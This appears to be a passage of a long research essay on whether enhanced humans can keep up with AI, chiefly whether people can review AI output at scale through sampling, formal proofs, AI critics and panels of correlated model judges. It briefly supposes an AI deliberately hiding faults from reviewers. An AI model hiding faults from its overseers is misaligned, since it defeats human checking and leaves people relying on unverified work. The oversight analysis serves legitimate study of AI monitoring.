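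With *T* at 4 months, the same calculation gives billion-billion-fold growth over 20 years, which is mainly a reason to doubt that such fast doubling could last that long. Forethought expects the largest training runs to reach power and other limits after growing about another 10,000-fold, probably well within a decade.

Developing the technology would also take time. In the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, a post about the dangers of enhancement, one reader guessed about 50 years in all. The reader expected scientists to wait until a lightly modified generation had safely reached adulthood before trying anything stronger, but admitted they had not looked into the subject. Someone suggested in reply that the technical work might take 5 or 10 years with roughly $200 million to $1 billion in funding, after which the children would still have to grow up.

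Enhancing adults would avoid that wait, but *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* gives reasons to expect that developing the methods would take decades, unless someone funds the research on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Geneticists can learn which genes matter by studying people who are already alive, whereas a scientist who tries a new treatment on an adult brain may wait a year for a single data point. Adult brains have also lost much of the flexibility they had in childhood.

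### Can many ordinary minds equal one better mind?

Forethought's paper on the software intelligence explosion models gains in AI quality as if they were extra researchers working in parallel. A critic questioned this approach in an online discussion of the paper. The critic thought that within a few months of an intelligence explosion starting, the best AI systems might make advances that practically no number of humans could make in the same time, except perhaps by something closer to brute-force search than to thinking.

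To show why, the critic imagined a clever person who could memorise and understand the entire internet. This person would approach research in a way nobody had tried, and might make discoveries that were easy with that approach but nearly impossible with any other. If so, past data on how quickly ideas get harder to find would be of little use for predicting what this person could do in a year.

Tom Davidson, one of the paper's two authors, agreed that perhaps no number of average researchers could match a super-genius. His method moves up in small steps instead of comparing the two directly. Suppose researchers who are one standard deviation more productive make progress 1.5 times as fast, and tripling the number of researchers has the same effect. Davidson assumes that every further standard deviation also multiplies progress by 1.5. A mind that makes research ten times as fast is then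 about 5.7 standard deviations up, which is equivalent to multiplying the number of researchers by 3^5.7, or roughly 500.

Davidson's model assumes that extra copies keep helping at the same rate however many there are. He calls this "unrealistic in the extreme" for literal copies, so he isn't claiming that a company could get the same result by hiring 500 times as many people. He makes the assumption because most of the "copies" in his model stand for better thinking, and he hopes the two simplifications roughly cancel out.

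This conversion favors enhanced humans. If enhancement makes human research ten times as fast, *k* is about 500 by Davidson's example, and the delay with *T* at 4 rises from 13 months to 36. Davidson also guessed that gains near the top of human ability may be larger than average, because the most capable person alive has no competition for the ideas that only they can reach. An enhanced person beyond the present human range would have the same advantage.

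But the extra time lasts only while the quality of AI systems' thinking doesn't improve, and Davidson expects better thinking to account for a large part, and probably most, of AI progress in this period. His settings imply that AI researchers work four times as fast for every tenfold increase in effective training compute, which combines raw computing power with better training methods. His other method of calculation gave 2.2 times. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that effective training compute is currently growing more than tenfold a year. At these rates, AI systems that began level with unenhanced people would match a tenfold enhancement in 20 to 35 months through better thinking alone.

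If the critic is right, enhanced humans who have fallen behind in quality are worse off than the formula suggests, because they couldn't make up for it with numbers, even if they could find enough people.

### Which of the four advantages could humans acquire?

Enhanced people who remain biological would still multiply by birth and share what they know through language, so repeated enhancement would raise human capacity only slowly. If each generation arrived 20 years after the last and was ten times as capable, human capacity would double about every six years. An AI whose capacity doubled every year would then take only about 20% longer to catch up than if human capacity had stayed constant. One that doubled every four months would take about 6% longer.

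Serial speed would be of limited use to a biological person even if it were available. Gwern, in *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, considers a room from a Japanese cartoon where a year passes inside for each day outside. A scientist who went in would come out a year older. If her hard drive failed or she needed to ask a colleague a question, she would have to wait until the door opened. She could learn enough for a dozen doctorates, but only by spending the best decades of her life there. Gwern concludes that a world with such rooms would look much like the present one.

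An upload running at the same speed avoids most of these problems. It doesn't age, it can still reach the internet (though each reply seems to take 365 times as long), and it can work on something else or slow itself down while it waits.

Fast AI tools wouldn't remove this limit for a biological person either. By Amdahl's law, a job takes at least as long as the person's part of it, however fast the software gets. Gwern argues that this gives employers a reason to replace the person as soon as a general AI is even slightly better at using the tools.

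Uploads could have all four advantages, as Sotala's survey also suggested. Holden Karnofsky's *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, on Cold Takes, describes people in software whom anyone with the file could copy instantly and perhaps run thousands or millions of times faster. An upload could make hundreds of copies of itself to try different ways of learning a skill, then copy the most successful one. It could also pool knowledge by having copies study a question in depth and summarise their findings for the original. Merging is more speculative, though copies of one upload would at least share the common ancestor that current merging methods need.

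If uploads count as enhanced humans, then the important division is between biological and digital minds, and some humans are on the digital side. This wouldn't help biological humans much. If someone copied a mathematician's brain into software, she would have thousands of very fast colleagues who shared her memories, but she herself would think no faster than before.

Uploads might also have trouble competing with AI systems for hardware. By Ege Erdil's figures for brains and language models, an upload running at normal human speed would use as much computing power as 20 to 200 copies of a model writing 50 tokens a second. A faithful emulation could need far more, and an efficient one could need less. *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* says that whole brain emulation would work as a form of enhancement, but that it is very dangerous and will probably take longer than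 reprogenetics.

### Enhancement for a task that can be finished

Enhanced humans don't have to stay ahead of digital minds forever if they only need to finish one particular job. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares see that job as alignment, which means making sure that a superintelligence has goals that are safe for people. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they argue that enhanced researchers would need only enough ability to work out how to build such a system, and wouldn't have to match it afterwards.

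Yudkowsky and Soares want enhancement more for reliability than for output. Alchemists felt they understood how to make gold, and couldn't tell that feeling from real understanding. Scientists still tend to hold on to a favourite theory until experiments have refuted it several times, which is usually harmless. But Yudkowsky and Soares think the first serious mistake with superintelligence could kill everyone. People one or two steps beyond Einstein might notice when they were rationalising, and might be right when they expected an idea to work.

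Nobody knows whether higher intelligence has this effect. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* pointed out that millions of people have an IQ above 145 (estimates in the discussion ranged from one million to eleven million) and almost none work on AI risk, which suggests that intelligence adds little to strategic competence. This evidence will persuade only readers who already think these people should be working on AI risk. Choosing a cause may also be a different skill from finding the flaw in one's own proof. Still, the observation is a reason not to expect good judgment to rise automatically with IQ.

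A small field is easier to transform than the whole of research. If 1,000 people who are each a hundred times as productive join a field of 3,000, the field's capacity rises about 34-fold. Work that would have taken a century would then take about three years, ignoring duplicated effort and steps that can't be sped up.

The formula estimates how long enhancement postpones the date at which AI overtakes human researchers. But alignment researchers have to finish before somebody builds a dangerous AI, and enhancement doesn't postpone that date. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore write that their plan can't run alongside AI development. They have in mind many enhanced researchers with years or decades to work, and they don't expect such people to win a race against the AI industry over the next six years.

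### If AI development stops

If governments halted AI development, AI capacity would stop doubling and humans would not fall behind. Even an imperfectly enforced ban would make the delay from enhancement much longer. If the ban stretched the doubling time *T* to ten years, a tenfold enhancement would delay the point at which humans fall behind by 33 years.

But a halt might be hard to maintain for that long. *HIA and X-risk part 2* contrasts "Red" research, which applies enormous resources to ideas that already work, with "Blue" research, which looks for new ideas. A regulator can find a large data centre by its chips and electricity use. Blue research also brings AGI closer in the long run, but it needs little more than ordinary computers and conversation, so a ban might miss it.

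*Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* argues that the danger returns when a pause ends unless people have used the pause to prepare something more lasting. On this view, if enhancement is the only lasting solution, having it a year sooner is worth as much as extending the pause by a year.

The same piece calculates the benefit of an earlier solution. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in any year, given that it hasn't arrived already, the chance that it still hasn't arrived is about 13% after 40 years and 8% after 50. A solution ready in year 40 instead of year 50 would therefore prevent a catastrophe in about 5% of cases. If the yearly chance is 10%, the figure is about 1%. There is still some benefit if timelines are fairly short, although the calculation assumes that enhancement would end the danger and that AGI would be a catastrophe without it.

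Enhanced people might also make a halt easier to achieve. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from If Anyone Builds It, suggests that they could design better treaties and professional rules, and that if they sped up science and medicine, there would be less reason to rush towards superhuman AI. *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* also makes the second argument but doubts the effect would be large, since many people who build AI presumably want money, power or status and would find another justification.

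### Would enhanced people speed up AI?

The formula treats *T* as fixed, but people are still doing much of the research that determines it. *HIA and X-risk part 2* lists every reason its author could think of why enhancement, or human intelligence amplification (HIA), might raise existential risk (X-risk), which here means the danger that AGI kills everyone. He doesn't believe many of them as stated, but says some give him real pause.

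The most direct concern is that cleverer people most help research limited by difficult ideas, such as Blue research. Red research gains less directly, but its money and status attract talented people. Regulation may gain least, because it depends on explaining the danger to many people and giving them time to take it in, and most of them won't be enhanced.

A modest reduction in *T* would cancel the delay. Suppose that humans start with a thousandfold lead and AI capacity doubles every 4 months (*T* = 4), so AI would draw level in about 40 months. A tenfold enhancement would delay this to about 53 months. But if enhanced people also reduced *T* to 3, AI would draw level after about 40 months, the same as without enhancement. If they reduced *T* to 2, it would draw level after about 27 months.

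Such a reduction is plausible. Forethought's formula implies that software progress would become about three times as fast if human AI researchers became ten times as productive and this had the same effect as working ten times as fast. Even if only half of AI's growth came from software, *T* would fall from 4 months to about 2.

Alignment research would speed up as well, but perhaps not as much. *HIA and X-risk part 2* argues that capabilities researchers can run many experiments at once and combine the ideas that work. Progress in alignment more often consists of learning why an approach must fail, and a newcomer has to understand most of those failures before knowing where to look. Enhancement that produced many fairly clever people would therefore help capabilities more than alignment, which mainly needs a few extremely clever ones. And if alignment is going to take longer than AGI at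 present speeds, speeding both up equally won't change that.

*HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025), an earlier post by the same author, makes the case in favour. Its shortest argument is a reversal test. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the risk from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the safest, so more intelligence probably helps. The later post replies that laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are now, so a sudden change in either direction could weaken them.

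tsvibt also argues that good outcomes depend on ideas more than bad ones do. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. He adds that cleverer AI researchers might see the danger in their own work, and that others would find it harder to carry on if a large number of obviously more capable people told them to stop. He accepts that very intelligent people can deceive themselves, but thinks they find this harder when a danger is concrete and close.

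These replies depend on what enhanced people would choose to do, and there is little evidence about that beyond what very clever people do now. Many of them work on making AI more capable, despite years of public warnings. Both posts assume that enhancement would be open to everyone, so nobody could reserve it for people who promised to work on safety. A halt to AI development would eliminate many of the best-paid jobs in Red research before enhanced children were old enough to take them, but it would do much less to keep them out of Blue research.

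## Can people check AI work without matching its speed and numbers?

Enhanced humans may not need to keep up with digital minds if they can check what digital minds produce. Checking some kinds of work takes much less effort than doing it, so a few people could approve or reject the output of a much larger number of AIs. This is the usual reply to the argument about copying and speed, but even for these kinds of work, there may be too much output for people to check.

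### Where checking is easy

Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give 8,051 takes several minutes with a pencil, but checking that 83 and 97 are the answer takes one multiplication. The gap grows with larger numbers. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, imagines multiplying two primes of 1,000 digits each. A computer can check proposed factors of the product in a split second, but finding them is practically impossible, and internet security depends on that difference.

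Wei gives more familiar examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve and very little time to check. A team of engineers needs years to write the code for a website like Instagram, but checking whether the site works doesn't take long. The second example is weaker because a visitor can see that the photos load but not whether the site leaks passwords.

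NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems are far harder to solve than to check, though nobody has proved it. But NP includes only problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check, so we can't infer from this belief that checking is easier than solving for problems outside NP.

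Mathematicians can make almost any proof easy to check by writing it in a formal language such as Lean. A program then tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The person using the program doesn't have to follow the proof, but she does have to confirm that the formal statement, with its definitions, means what she thinks it means. A formal proof of 1,000 pages therefore takes her no longer to check than one of ten pages, provided the statement is equally short.

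### Wentworth's objection

Factorisation also provides an example of work that is harder to check than to produce. Anyone can make a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two primes, but there is no known quick way to confirm this from the number alone. The checker can solve this problem by requiring the maker to supply the factors too.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth disagrees with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who in Wentworth's account believes that checking solutions is generally easy. Wentworth thinks that if he researched almost anything in his house in depth, such as his keyboard, desk or refrigerator, he would find faults that make his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. Buyers don't know to look for these faults, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects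 alignment research that people delegate to AI to go wrong in the same way.

In the comments he adds some harder cases. In one, a product fails that needed 100 workers to do their parts correctly, and the worker who built one component can't tell, even afterwards, whether his part was to blame. In another, a biology paper claims that a certain protein controls inflammation after surgery. A reader can look for signs of invented data but can't confirm the claim from the paper alone. In a third, a contractor delivers a large piece of code. Formal tools could check it against a precise description of what the customer wants, but writing that description might take as much work as writing the code.

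Several commenters disagreed with him. One argued that a buyer with limited time only needs the refrigerator to improve his life, and hasn't made a mistake just because an expert could find a better design with far more effort. Another pointed out that a good code reviewer sends back anything too hard to follow, so the dangerous cases are those where the reviewer is confident but wrong. A sensible overseer could also assume that the AI might be untrustworthy and give it only tasks that are easy to check.

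These are good answers for ordinary delegation. Finding every fault in a refrigerator is hard, but building a better refrigerator is harder, so Wentworth's example doesn't show that making is easier than checking. For overseeing AI, though, whether people can check the work well enough matters more than whether checking is easier than making. An overseer who assigned only easily checked tasks would get no AI help with the rest, which include much of alignment research.

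Long arguments are hard to check even when every step is simple. If each of 1,000 steps has a 0.1% chance of containing an error, the argument has a 63% chance of containing at least one. A single error can ruin the conclusion, and a reader who samples 1% of the steps has only a 1% chance of finding it, so she has to read them all.

Other faults take years to appear. A laboratory can put decades of wear on an artificial hip in a few months, but it may miss how a patient's body slowly reacts to the worn material. Digital minds would also have to wait years to see that reaction, though they could design thousands more hips in the meantime.

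### Easier for whom?

When people say that checking work is easier than making it, they usually mean for the same worker. If a digital mind makes the work and a person checks it, the difference in their speed also matters.

Suppose an analyst needs ten hours to write a report and one hour to check somebody else's. A digital mind that works 30 times as fast can write the report in 20 minutes. In each hour, one copy produces three reports, which keep three analysts busy. In general, each copy needs

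*v*/*a* checkers

where *v* is its speed compared with a person's and *a* is how many times longer the work takes a person to make than to check. For one analyst to keep up with 1,000 such copies, *a* would have to be 30,000. Factorising large numbers passes that test easily, but writing reports doesn't come close.

### How many reviewers would it take?

The total amount of checking is

reviewer hours = outputs × share checked × hours per check

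Anthropic has reported about 30,000 agents working on its main internal platform. If each finished four pieces of work a day, they would produce 120,000. If each piece took 15 minutes to check, reviewing everything would take 30,000 hours a day, which would require 3,750 people working eight hours each. Reviewing 1% would require about 38 people.

A large company could hire 3,750 reviewers, though it might struggle to find that many who understand AI research. If output doubled every four months, it would need 30,000 a year later. The estimate also assumes that a proper check takes 15 minutes. If it took an hour, the company would need 15,000 people from the start.

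Most managers would choose the 38. Whether that is enough depends on how common the faults are. If 1% of outputs contain some ordinary mistake, the 1,200 daily checks will include about 12 examples, which is enough to notice the problem and estimate its size. Now suppose that a more serious fault occurs once in 10,000 outputs. The agents produce about 12 of these a day. The chance that at least one is in the sample is

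1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,200 ≈ 11%

On average, the reviewers would come across their first faulty output after about eight days, by which time roughly 100 would have gone into use. For a 95% chance of coming across one on any given day, they would need to check about 30,000 outputs a day, a quarter of the total, which would take about 940 people.

Even if reviewers check 1,200 random outputs and find no faults, the true fault rate could still be as high as 0.25% (at 95% confidence), or 300 faulty outputs a day.

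Reviewers can do better by choosing what to check. They might look at every change to a payment system but few changes to button colours. This works if they know where serious faults are likely to be, which is harder if the AI is trying to hide them.

### What enhancement would improve

Enhancement could help reviewers check work faster and notice more of its faults. The calculation above assumed that they notice every fault in the work they check, but the table starts with 38 reviewers who notice half. It shows their chance of catching the one-in-10,000 fault on a given day.

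| Reviewers | Checks a day | Chance of catching the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Unenhanced | 1,200 | 6% |
| Notice every fault | 1,200 | 11% |
| Twice as fast | 2,400 | 11% |
| Twice as fast and notice every fault | 2,400 | 21% |
| Ten times as fast and notice every fault | 12,000 | 70% |

The improvement in the last row would be remarkable, but it may be out of reach. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer needs ten minutes to read a 2,500-word report. Even if she understood it instantly, a 15-minute check would still take ten minutes. Enhancement won't speed up any program she has to run or experiment she has to repeat, either.

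Enhancement does not reduce the number of outputs. If that number doubles every four months, its growth will cancel a tenfold gain in reviewing speed in about 13 months, as in the earlier calculation about research.

The formula assumes that someone can do the check, so it leaves out what may be the best reason to want enhanced reviewers. They might be able to check an argument that today's experts can't follow, even if it took them a month.

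### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose reviewers faced a smaller version of this problem. It analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which other developers normally review before accepting. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of accepted pull requests per engineer. Developers had no spending limit on the AI tools.

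By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, partly because there were more developers, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
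| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Human reviewers were working harder than these percentages suggest. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. People commented on about 39 of the 100 and about 65 of the 310. The number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

Careful review didn't get faster. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a human comment took more than about 63 hours from start to finish. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company kept up by sending fewer changes through careful review.

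He and colleagues looked for signs that the software had got worse and found few. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed flat or fell slightly. In the week after merging AI-written code, developers were about 5 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code, but also about 5 points more likely to open a new feature there. The extra bug fixes therefore seem to reflect more work overall rather than a particular need for repairs.

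One explanation is that much of the old human review was a formality. Another is that the faults take longer to show up. The study can't tell which is right, because its measures miss service failures and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. He and colleagues claim only to have evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also studied just one company, which was unusually keen on AI. But the review figures are simple counts, so they don't depend on the harder estimate of how much of the extra output AI caused.

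### Code written and software released

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They compared each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active user from the same week a year earlier, because a comparison group from the same year might have included many people who were using AI privately.

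The combined effects of three kinds of AI coding tools shrink at each stage between writing code and publishing a program. The three kinds are tools that complete a line as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure | Output after adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
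| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the need for people to review the changes and launch the product. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human work that follows is 0.25, which makes the two strong complements. If the formula given earlier for labour and experiments applied to a single stage, with equal weight on AI and human work, doubling the AI work would raise output by 21%, and unlimited AI work would raise it by only 26%. Their model has several stages, so these figures are only a rough guide to what 0.25 means.

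Review is probably only part of the explanation. A release can contain any number of changes, so a developer who writes twice as much may put more into each release instead of publishing more often. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose, especially in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in any of the four. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may have been slow to find them. If people were slow to find them, the limit is users' attention, which copying an AI doesn't increase either.

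### The 722 manuscripts

AI's work should be easiest to check in mathematics. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* came out in August 2026 with a formal proof for each result, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, covering 372 groups of results and written mostly by an unreleased model. Only about 42% of their main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

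If that percentage applies to the 372 groups of results, OpenAI formally proved about 156 of them, many more than in August. But it also published more than 200 groups without formally proving them. As at the software company, the amount of checking rose while the share of work checked fell.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one and affected two others that relied on it. It revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the problems, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the wrong sign. The withdrawn and revised papers make up 2.4% of the total, and the final figure is likely to be higher because mathematicians had barely begun to read the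 manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

OpenAI said that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro. If an expert needed one working week to check each manuscript, all 722 would take about 15 years of one person's time. A week may be too short, since IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that major results usually need months or years of review. People had failed to solve some of these problems for decades, so checking a result is still far easier for a person than producing one, but it takes longer than the model took to produce it.

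Some of the manuscripts are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

Clear writing wouldn't necessarily help reviewers choose what to read, because how well a paper is written may not reflect whether its result is correct. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues that reviewers used to treat a polished paper as a sign of careful work, because polish took effort. Now that AI can supply polish without that effort, one author can generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle.

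OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Sutherland wants it to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. That would help readers judge how far to trust an unverified proof, because they would know how often the model had produced a convincing but false one.

By late November, at least one important result was in use before anyone had confirmed it. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, says a number theorist's work became simpler thanks to OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The proof was still awaiting verification, and he didn't know whether anyone understood it. The same page mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician at Anthropic announced in November, and cites another newspaper's claim that researchers verified it within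 about a week. The page doesn't explain how they did so, but if the claim holds up, it would be a striking example of fast checking.

### When the check itself is wrong

In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Mint reports that its model took 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. The Lean proof ran without errors, so mathematicians had good reason to study the accompanying paper.

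Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof and the paper didn't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs, so the problem is probably not fatal. But a mathematician who read the paper to understand the verified proof would have been reading something Lean hadn't verified.

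Formal statements can go wrong in a more basic way, through a wrong definition. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and nobody has proved it. If someone wrote a definition of "prime" that accidentally included every odd number, Lean would accept a proof a few lines long, because every even number above 2 is 1 plus another odd number. Every step would be valid, but the theorem would not be Goldbach's conjecture, and a person would still have to notice that.

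OpenAI has taken a more cautious approach to a later result about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. It is withholding the model's 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it. This avoids another flood of unchecked work, but it also prevents other people from checking the proof for mistakes.

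Software tests have similar weaknesses. A test that requires a list of names in one particular order will reject a correct program that returns them in another. When serious faults are rare, such mistakes can take up most of the checkers' time. Suppose an automatic test catches all 12 of the serious faults that the 30,000 agents produce each day, but also wrongly rejects 1% of good work. It would flag about 1,212 outputs, of which 1,200 would be false alarms. Checking the flagged outputs at 15 minutes each would occupy 38 people. That is still far better than checking a random sample of the same size, which would contain a serious fault on only one day in nine. If the test wrongly rejected 10% of good work, checking the flagged outputs would take 375 people.

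### Using AI to check AI

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, suggests using another AI to reduce the time each check takes. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he notes that people are bad at finding subtle bugs in a large program but can much more easily tell whether a possible bug is real if another AI points it out.

Suppose an AI critic reads all 120,000 outputs and flags one in 20, and a person needs two minutes to confirm or dismiss each flag. Checking the flags would take 200 hours a day, or 25 people working eight hours each. That is fewer people than the 1% sample needed, even though the critic would read every output.

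But they would cover only the faults that the critic found. Confirming that a particular bug exists is much easier than confirming that no bugs remain. When the critic finds nothing, the human reviewer has to trust it or search herself. At the software company, where automated review reached 84% of pull requests, developers already made that choice every day.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Of the points that only the AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct, so a human panel would gain from adding an AI reviewer. Replacing the whole panel with AI would lose many of its criticisms. Three AI reviewers commented on 83.0% of the parts of a paper that a human panel did, but made only 46.3% of the same specific criticisms. AI reviewers also made the same criticism of the same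 part of a paper as one another 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for human reviewers, so a second AI reviewer adds less than a second person would.

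## Do more copies give better judgment?

AI reviewers of scientific papers repeated one another's criticisms about six times as often as human reviewers did. This overlap matters most for questions of judgment, where the answers can't be checked mechanically. A company with 140,000 copies of a model could ask them all whether a line of research is promising and go with the majority. But if the copies all go wrong on the same questions, the majority will be no more accurate than a single copy.

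### Why a jury can beat a judge

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how reliable a majority is. Suppose that an odd number of judges, *n*, vote on a yes-or-no question, that each is right with probability *p*, and that they make their errors independently. The probability that exactly *k* of them are right is

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* judges out of *n*. Adding this up for every *k* above *n*/2 gives the probability that the majority is right.

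If three doctors each diagnose a condition correctly 70% of the time, their majority is right in 78.4% of cases, because all three are right in 34.3% and exactly two in 44.1%. A majority of eleven such doctors would be right 92% of the time, and a majority of 101 more than 99.99% of the time. Condorcet's jury theorem generalises this result to any jury whose members are each right more than half the time, with the majority's chance of being right approaching 100% as the jury grows. Voting makes things worse when each member is right less than half the time. For example, three doctors who are each right 40% of the time reach the correct diagnosis by majority in only 35% of cases.

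The theorem fails without independence. If one doctor misses a shadow on an X-ray because she is tired, the other two will probably see it. If all three learned from the same faulty textbook, they will all repeat its mistake, and so would any number of their classmates. Copies of a model resemble the classmates because they share any misconception in their weights. Their answers differ only because of their contexts and randomness in the choice of tokens.

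### The effective number of judges

Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two judges. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always err together. The share of judges who are right varies from question to question, with a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* for independent judges and *p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n* for correlated ones. The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose vote would vary just as much:

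effective number = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same formula for votes among several chains of reasoning about one question.

| ρ | Ten judges | A thousand judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

With ρ = 0.6, a thousand copies and a billion copies are both equivalent to about 1.7 independent judges, because the effective number of independent judges can never exceed 1/ρ.

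The effective number doesn't fully determine how often the majority is right. Suppose a thousand judges are each right 70% of the time and ρ is 0.6. In an arrangement from *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026), the judges all copy a single opinion on 60% of questions and vote independently on the other 40%. The majority is right on 70% of the copied questions and nearly all the rest, or 82% overall.

Now suppose instead that 70% of questions are easy, and each judge gets 93% of them right. The other 30% contain a trap, and each judge gets only 16% of those right. The correlation is still 0.6, but the majority gets almost all the trap questions wrong and is right only 70% of the time overall, no more often than one judge. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as the number of judges grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of questions on which a typical judge is more likely to be wrong than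 right. A shortcut in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) converts the effective number directly into an accuracy, but it misses the difference between the two arrangements because it gives 71% for both.

### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Asking the same model several times hardly improves its judgment. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four kinds of task, such as deciding whether a program was correct or whether evidence supported a claim. When they asked the same model several times with some randomness, the median correlation between its errors was 1.00, and a majority of three votes was barely better than a single vote. The correlation was about 0.6 between different families of openly available models.

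These are latent correlations, which describe the hidden leanings behind the votes and are usually higher than ρ. Li and Hai derive a separate formula for them. If each model is right 80% of the time and the latent correlation is 0.6, even a majority vote among infinitely many models is wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for a single model.

Models from different companies also share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that both erred chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. In *Great Models Think Alike and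 this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar errors, using a measure that accounts for how confident each model was.

Some of these shared errors may be correct answers. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will agree on the right one and all be marked wrong. Such questions make up a larger share of a strong model's apparent mistakes than of a weak model's, so they could explain some of the trend.

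The panels that companies might use do little better. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, which made the panel worth 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation.

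Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on tasks like these. The comparison favors people because he counted whatever most of 100 human annotators chose as the right answer, even if it was a common misconception. He also drew the human votes at random from the pooled answers, which removes any habits of error that particular people share.

Newer models are more accurate but not more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between them was 0.56, so the three counted as 1.4 independent judges. On a second dataset, the correlation was 0.60.

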